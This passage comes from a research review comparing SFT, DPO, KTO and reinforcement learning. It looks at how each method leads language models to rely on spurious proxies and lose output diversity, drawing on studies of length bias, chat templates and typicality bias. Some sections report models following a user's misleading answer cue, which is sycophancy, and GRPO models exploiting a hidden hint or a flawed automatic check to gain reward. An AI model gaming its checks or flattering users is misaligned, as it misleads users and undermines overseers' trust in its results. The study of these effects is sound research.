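Most of the gap between the methods already existed at 10% contamination. In the arithmetic dataset with common words, SFT was 22 points behind DPO at 10% and 21 points behind at 90%. The change in a method's accuracy between the two levels is therefore a better measure of how it responds to the spurious feature than its overall score. Across all nine datasets, the average absolute change was 7.6 points for SFT, 2.3 for KTO and 1.1 for DPO.

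This could mean that DPO is robust, but the DPO models may also have changed very little. SFT ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, KTO for one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and DPO for one at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate times the number of epochs, a crude measure of the amount of training, was 12 times as large for SFT as for KTO and 20 times as large as for DPO. DPO's average accuracy on passages stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the dataset. Scores for the original models would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports none.

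Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model uses dates, because a right answer with an irrelevant date added would normally still count as correct. In the paper's example of a contaminated pair, the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the date in the preferred answer is relevant. A model trained on many such pairs might learn only to give dates when asked about time.

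The rejected answers in the feature-ambiguity datasets lack the feature, which gives DPO the strongest possible contrast. The experiment therefore covers only the case where imitation and contrast both favour the marker, and it includes no ties like those Moya and colleagues used.

Finally, the study did not vary the divergence alone. SFT, DPO and KTO differ in their loss functions, targets, use of bad answers and the settings above, and any of these differences could explain the results.

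### Checking the three predictions

The first prediction was that SFT copies a marker at about its frequency in the data. The "no answer" dataset allows a rough check, because this marker does affect accuracy. Suppose the model says "no answer" as often as its training data does, and the judge always marks this as wrong. At 10% contamination, the observed accuracy of 46.5% would then mean that the model is right on about 52% of the questions it attempts. At 90%, it would attempt only a tenth of the questions and score about 5%.

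The observed score was 10.8%, which corresponds to saying "no answer" 79% of the time. This is roughly what the prediction implies, but "no answer" may have been correct for some test questions, which would distort the estimate.

The second prediction was that mode-seeking training makes a model use a majority marker every time and drop a minority one. If DPO were mode-seeking, its models should have said "no answer" almost every time at 90% contamination, and their accuracy should have collapsed, but accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the DPO models may have barely changed and because DPO's loss isn't a reverse KL.

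These data cannot test the third prediction, that the difference disappears when a model can fit its target. SFT and preference training have different targets, so the models they produce could differ even if each fitted its target perfectly.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) did measure how often a model used an incidental feature, in this case a character's name. They labelled multiple-choice questions A or B and wrote answers for two characters, starting each answer with the character's name. "Alice" answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while "Bob" does the reverse. After SFT on equal numbers of answers from both, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model used each name about half the time, which matches the first prediction.

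The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on A questions, with a reward only for correct answers. It came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the questions differed only in their label.

When the researchers started the SFT model's answer with one name or the other, the name determined which questions the model answered and which it refused. They changed only the name, so the experiment directly measures the model's reliance on this proxy.

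The target explains the spread of "Alice" as well as mode-seeking does. Bob never answers an A question correctly, so the starting model's correct answers to A questions all begin with "I am Alice". SFT on those answers would have the same target. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two characters earn equal rewards, policy-gradient training without a penalty increases the lead of the initially more common one, much as in Sinha and colleagues' equation.

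Counting markers in a model's outputs can be misleading if the model chooses the most probable token at every step, because this magnifies small imbalances. If a model's first token decides whether its answer contains a date, and the probability of a date is 60%, this method produces a date every time. A marker can therefore look universal even when the model fits the training data perfectly under forward KL.

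### The same opinions under SFT, DPO and GRPO

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture more finely. They used survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. An opinion isn't a spurious feature in the sense used here, but the design shows how each method handles majority and minority answers in the training data.

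Every sequence of methods amplified the majority when the models answered directly. This goes against the first prediction, under which SFT alone should have reproduced the mixture. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so choosing the most probable answer doesn't explain it. But when the models reasoned before answering, their opinions followed the mixture much more closely.

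The results also contradicted the second prediction. Sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the majority least, while SFT and sequences ending in DPO amplified it more. We would expect the opposite even from the exact optimum. Suppose 70% of the examples favour one answer, the model can't tell which examples these are, and matching an example receives a reward of 1. The majority answer then receives 0.4 more reward on average. With a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.1 and a balanced starting model, the optimal model gives the majority answer 98% of the time.

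Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's training signal was too weak. When most of the sampled answers to a question are the same, their rewards hardly differ, so the model learns little from them. If they are right, the GRPO runs stopped well short of their optimum.

A second experiment showed a clearer difference between SFT, which imitates examples, and DPO, which contrasts them. Liu and colleagues started with 11 SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained them further on new mixtures. Another round of SFT brought every version back to an even split when the new mixture was close to balanced. DPO on balanced data left the models near their original opinions, and the most extreme ones returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the examples opposed those opinions. For some starting models, no mixture restored balance when the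 training sequence included GRPO.

The log-linear policy from the earlier section behaves the same way, because balanced pairs cancel out under DPO but not under SFT. GRPO has the further problem that a model with extreme opinions rarely produces the opposing answer. A developer who wants to remove dates from a model's answers may therefore find SFT on suitable examples easier than training on balanced preference data.

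### Changed rules and changed appearance

A model can also learn a shortcut in how it reads the prompt. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RL on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt said that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests kept the rules but changed the colour of the cards or the city.

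Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power for each. The table shows performance under the changed conditions as a percentage, which for the changed directions is the share of correct steps.

| Change in the test | Before | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
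| New card values, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New directions, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New directions, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The direction of the KL doesn't directly explain this contrast. On the training prompts, a model that always counts a jack as 10 fits the example answers and earns full reward, as does a model that reads the rule in the prompt, so neither objective distinguishes between them. The fixed rule may be easier to learn, as the work on extractability would suggest.

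The reinforcement learning runs also used a checking program, which gave the model feedback on its errors so it could try again. With one check, performance on new card values improved by 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 points with ten.

Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first. Applied directly to the base model, it failed because the answers were too disorganised to earn useful rewards. After too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rule. A little SFT can teach the form of an answer even when the content of the examples is bad. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on just eight examples with the right form but corrupted reasoning raised accuracy after GRPO to 69.3%, from 35.0% with GRPO alone.

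### Replies that credit the prompts or the data

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) argues that SFT failed in these tests because the instructions never varied during training. The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the model trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then had to use numbers or arbitrary symbols that the prompt defined.

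To find out what the model had learned, they built a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old commands. A model could therefore succeed only by ignoring the instructions. The table gives the success rates of a Qwen model in per cent. "Reasoning" means that the training examples included worked-out reasoning.

| Training | Old commands | Numbers | Symbols | Fake test |
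|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| SFT, answers only, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

The first model relied on the old commands. Replacing them with random words in training, and defining those words in each prompt, removed this reliance. SFT minimises the same forward KL in both cases, so the change in data removed the shortcut. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the SFT model close to the original by penalising either KL divergence or changes to its weights. This helped with new commands, but less than varied prompts did.

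The reinforcement learning run had no KL penalty and began with ten steps of SFT on examples with reasoning. Training on such examples already weakens the shortcut, as the third row shows, so part of the run's apparent advantage over answers-only SFT may come from those ten steps.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to the amount of data instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with both methods. Reinforcement learning used eight sampled answers per problem, while SFT normally saw only one correct answer. On other kinds of reasoning, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem scored lower.

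SFT performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning when trained on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong final results eliminated the remaining difference, perhaps because many of them still contained useful steps. The larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, which may help on unfamiliar problems.

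SFT on the best dataset beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of that dataset's answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the other 10% came from a larger model. SFT can therefore transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but this result doesn't show that a model would learn the same things from SFT without such answers.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, reached a different result with answers from the base model. On a counting task, Chaudhry gave GRPO and SFT the same prompts and automatic check, and ran SFT only on the correct answers. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on test problems, even though SFT had 27 tuning runs and GRPO had none. Sampling new answers for SFT in three rounds closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap.

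Neither the prompts alone nor the KL penalty, which Chaudhry set to zero, can explain GRPO's lead over SFT. Unlike SFT, GRPO learned from wrong answers and took fresh samples at every step. SFT's data was also heavily weighted towards easy problems. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 correct answers came from the hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gains. The study used one model and one artificial task, and it measured accuracy rather than reliance on a shortcut.

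### Length in preference training

The best-known shortcut in preference training is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied it, and Shuieh and colleagues cite that paper as an example of models learning only to write longer responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) described the correlation between reward and length as spurious and proposed separating the features inside the reward model.

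*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews later work and finds the correlation with length in reward models from the first uses of RLHF to the present. Models trained with either RLHF or DPO learn to write longer answers, and RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the data. This amplification resembles mode-seeking, but a small reward bonus for length and a weak penalty would together have the same effect.

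Attempts to control length have had mixed results. *Reward Bias Substitution* found that balancing response lengths in the data and separating length from quality in the reward model both weakened the correlation with length. But both methods also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall, and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. In reasoning tasks, a constant penalty on length led models to cut their reasoning short to earn reward.

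More flexible corrections have done better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a small model to estimate how reward changes with length, without assuming the relationship is linear. When the corrected reward model labelled data for DPO, the preferred and rejected answers differed less in length, and results improved on several benchmarks. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained reward models with a causal regulariser meant to keep irrelevant features from affecting the reward. These models gave better results under PPO than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

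However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) still measured correlations of about 0.27 and 0.30 between length and reward in two Skywork reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias. These correlations may partly reflect the content of longer answers rather than length itself.

### Changing only the cue

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as the user remarking, "I think the answer is B". Following such a remark is a simple form of sycophancy. They measured how much the cue raised the probability of the wrong option and tracked this effect through training.

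In the open Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, the effect of the cue grew between DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights hardly changed in that final stage. To locate the cause, Gupta and colleagues ran two smaller models from each stage with the other stage's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61–73% of the way to the other stage's level.

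However, most of the base models already followed cues in plain text, so reinforcement learning didn't create the habit. In the chat format, the Llama base model rarely gave correct answers, so there were few that a cue could change. SFT on about 200 ordinary examples without cues made it follow cues in that format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Since those 200 examples had no cues to copy, SFT seems to have carried an existing habit into the new format.

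This comes closer to measuring proxy reliance than the work of Shuieh and colleagues does, but it isn't a fair comparison of the methods because each stage starts from the previous one and uses different data. Meta's own version of the same Llama base model was less affected by cues than the final Tulu 3 model, so the rest of the training matters too.

The preference data may explain some of the differences between training recipes. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) studied when models use information from a passage in the prompt. After SFT, all four models tested were more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO weakened these tendencies in one model and strengthened some of them in another. On two of three datasets, the direction of the changes broadly matched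 the difference between preferred and rejected examples. This evidence is correlational, and fluent passages may differ from others in many ways.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a similar split in 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. The Instruct and Think models went through the same stages, but a bias towards harmless options appeared only in the Instruct model, at the DPO stage. The Instruct preference data compared chat responses, while the Think data compared strong and weak reasoning.

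Models can also learn a shortcut during reinforcement learning when the training setup rewards it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained models with GRPO in a clean setting and in one with either a hidden hint in the data or a flaw in the automatic check. The models in the second setting eventually earned more reward than the clean-run models by exploiting the hint or flaw, but they lost much of their ability to reason.

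## Can reliance on a proxy cause the loss of diversity?

Diversity collapse and proxy reliance can each occur without the other. If a model always gives Euclid's proof when asked why there are infinitely many primes, its answers have collapsed to one, but the proof is correct and relies on no spurious feature. A model that answers a question in 100 equally likely ways and adds an irrelevant date to each has lost no variety. If it picks the date at random from a list of twelve, the number of equally likely answers rises from 100 to 1,200.

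Relying on a proxy can reduce diversity, and the size of the loss depends on which answers have the proxy feature. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely answers, and training removes every answer without a date. The model keeps 500 answers if 500 had dates, but only 10 if 10 did. A yes-or-no feature that is equally common in every kind of content can at most halve the effective number of answers, so a larger loss requires a feature found in only a few kinds of content.

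### Raters who prefer familiar text

Familiarity is such a feature, because only a few answers can be the most typical ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the true reward:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The weight α measures the strength of the bias. In the exponential target of reward-based training, the extra term becomes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β). Multiplying this by the π_ref already there gives

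π_target(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( R_true(y)/β )

If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2. In the four-response example, this squares the odds of a date among correct answers from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so the share with a date rises from 80% to 94%. The chance that two sampled correct answers differ falls from 32% to 11%. The same bias therefore makes dates more common and reduces variety, even though the raters don't care about dates. Because the bias changes the target, a model that can fit the target would show both effects under either direction of the KL. MARA, the correction by GX-Chen and colleagues, instead gives rare answers a bonus, which amounts to setting α to −β and makes the exponent zero.

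To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model. They then estimated how strongly the difference in log-probability predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

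These values can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer is T tokens long, a reward based on the average log-probability per token gives an exponent of 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and T = 200, the exponent is only 1.03, whereas using α directly would give 6.7. At β = 0.001 it would be 3.85, so the measured bias could still sharpen the output a good deal when the penalty is weak.

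Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer or more complete answer might be both more typical and more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54–62% of pairs, but this comparison did not control for correctness. Some of the typicality may also come from the style of particular models. *One Bias After Another* linked some reward models' scores to how likely an answer was under Llama, Qwen or Gemma models compared with other models.

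Typicality bias in preference data can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%, so about 70% of the loss occurred before the model trained on any comparisons. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges.

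### What Verbalized Sampling recovers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to either request, but that the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a varied list. They prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, but not that a trained model will state accurate probabilities.

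In practice, the method recovered much of the lost variety. After DPO, Tulu 3's poems kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling and 23.8% with a direct request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
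| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all the gain of Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from writing several answers in one response, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

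The gains also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues found larger improvements in more capable models, while *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that the method removed at most 12% of the excess sampling error in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Creative Priming* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced varied output with the method, but an AI judge scored its quality at 85.2, compared with 89.7 for direct requests.

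These results show that the models could still write other answers. They are weak evidence on whether typicality bias had made those answers rare, because asking for several answers could increase diversity whatever had reduced it.

### The chat template as a learned cue

The format of the prompt can also make output less diverse. Developers usually wrap each request in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on the same requests with and without the template. Across nine tasks, output was more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. The table shows the average distance in meaning between completions of the same short story, and the entropy of the titles in book recommendations.

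| Model | Stories, template | Stories, bare text | Books, template | Books, bare text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.49 | 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.30 | 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.29 | 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 | 2.61 | 4.34 |

Only the format changed while each model's weights stayed the same, as a test of proxy reliance requires. The template is irrelevant to how good a story is, yet it strongly affected how varied the stories were. The Tulu model had SFT but no preference training, so the effect doesn't depend on reward-based training or a reverse KL.

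The template's exact markers mattered less than its dialogue layout. Replacing them with meaningless ones did little to increase diversity, and output was still clearly less varied with the plain words "user" and "assistant" than with bare text. With the template, the model's entropy was lower from early in the response. Asking a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to be creative raised its short-story diversity only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for bare text.

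To see whether the model learns this cue in training, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same data with and without the template.

| Format in training | Format in test | ROCStories | Story Cloze | WritingPrompts | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Template | Bare text | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Bare text | Bare text | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

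On the two short-story tasks, ROCStories and Story Cloze, the model trained on bare text produced almost as little variety as the one that used the template throughout. This suggests that a model associates the responses it learned with whatever format it saw in training, and relies on those responses somewhat less when the format is unfamiliar. On the other two tasks, longer stories and everyday questions, training on bare text preserved most or all of the extra variety, so the template itself also seems to reduce variety.

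The template is also useful because it cues the model to act as an assistant. Without it, the template-trained model's accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on school maths and from 31% to 16% on following precise instructions. Some of the additional variety may therefore come from responses that do the task badly. The model trained on bare text avoided this loss of accuracy, scoring 44% on maths and 31% on instructions.

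These results are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, who suppressed written reasoning and found that this did not restore diversity. They started each response with an empty reasoning section, which presumably left the rest of the chat format in place.

### A narrow default and a failure to adapt

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish what a model does by default from what it can do on request. They used two-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each answer expressed one side of a cultural value, and they trained models to favour one side. Default collapse means the model almost always takes the trained side when the prompt specifies neither. Steerability is the share of questions where the model can take either side when instructed, and recognition is the share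 where it can identify which side each answer expresses.

The table shows averages over 12 SFT runs of Llama 3.1, tested on new questions. The last column shows the results after further training on recognition questions alone.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Can follow instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
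| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Besides the values, which aren't themselves spurious features, SFT taught the models a shortcut of always choosing the trained side. This shortcut fits every training example, and no example asked for the other side, so the models could learn to ignore instructions to choose that side. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. The shortcut could therefore produce both the narrow default and the failure to adapt.

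Recognition training then largely separated the two. The model became steerable again but kept its narrow default, like the model that always gives Euclid's proof but could give another on request. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on the recognition prompts may have directly helped the model with the steering prompts.

The multiple-choice test also exaggerates the loss. When the models wrote answers in their own words, a judge rated how well they followed instructions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average for the side opposed to training fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models kept most of the ability, even though they almost never chose that side's answer from a list.

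Other training methods had similar effects. In RLHF, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.001 raised the share of trained-side defaults from 52% to 92%. At β = 0.001, the share was still 93% when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side. In DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. SFT and RLHF both produced a narrow default and reduced steerability, so neither effect requires a particular direction of the KL. The runs don't show which direction does more harm, because the methods also differed in their targets and training signals.

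### Are the missing answers gone?

A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so an answer is lost only in the sense that no ordinary prompt makes it likely. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt is a weak test for this loss, because a kind of answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from 98% of sets of 16 samples.

Changing the prompt is more informative. The results with lists, bare text and written instructions all suggest that models can still give many of the missing answers but are unlikely to do so by default. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that most general-purpose models describe the distribution of human behaviour more accurately than they reproduce it when sampled repeatedly. A model that gives only a few answers may therefore still be able to describe the wide range that people give.

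Evidence from changing the weights is harder to interpret. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of post-trained models to their pretrained state, which made correct answers more varied. The other layers may still have supported those answers, but the added variety may also have come from the restored weights. Recognition training worked after a few updates and restored steerability to over 90%, even on questions about work and family, which the models had not trained on. This suggests that much of the ability had survived, but recognition ended well above its original 76%, so the models had also learned something new.

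A simple test for the marker is to ask a model that dates every answer to leave the dates out. If it can do so without making its answers worse, it can still write dateless answers but is unlikely to unless asked. If it keeps adding dates, the tendency is stronger, though the model may have lost the ability to follow the instruction rather than the ability to write without dates.

### What a diversity score can show

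A diversity score needs a target for comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two independent responses to a prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and compares this with the same measure for the data the model should imitate. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models initially repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. On programming problems, some models were too varied and others not varied enough. SFT on enough human examples brought both the overly varied and the repetitive models closer to the human level.

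They also prove that the model's matching probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the forward KL. A forward KL of 0.01, for example, allows a difference of at most 0.1. So if SFT brings a model close to its target, the model can't be much narrower than the target.

A model can match the target's diversity score even when the marker's frequency is very different. Suppose the target includes a date in 90% of answers and the model does so in only 10%. If we compare answers only by whether they contain a date, two answers from the target match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so do two answers from the model, so their diversity scores are identical.

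The comparison also depends on whether low-quality outputs are counted. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li et al., 2025) counted only differences among good outputs. For open-ended programming tasks, a program had to run without errors, and two programs counted as different only if they gave different results. Preference-tuned models often had lower diversity by ordinary measures but produced more distinct valid programs than base or SFT models. This was because they produced many more valid programs, although those programs were less varied as a group.

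For example, if a base model writes 100 programs and 20 of them work, all different, it has produced 20 useful options. A tuned model that writes 90 working programs of 45 kinds has produced more than twice as many.

A large fall in diversity is therefore a reason to look for a feature that the remaining answers share, but an unchanged diversity score can't rule out a shortcut. To show that a proxy caused the fall, researchers would have to change the proxy and see whether diversity recovers. Yun and colleagues did this for the chat template. For typicality bias, researchers could train one model on the ordinary reward and another on that reward minus the estimated typicality term, then compare the diversity of the models' equally good answers. Verbalized Sampling can't replace that experiment, because it leaves the reward and the trained model unchanged.
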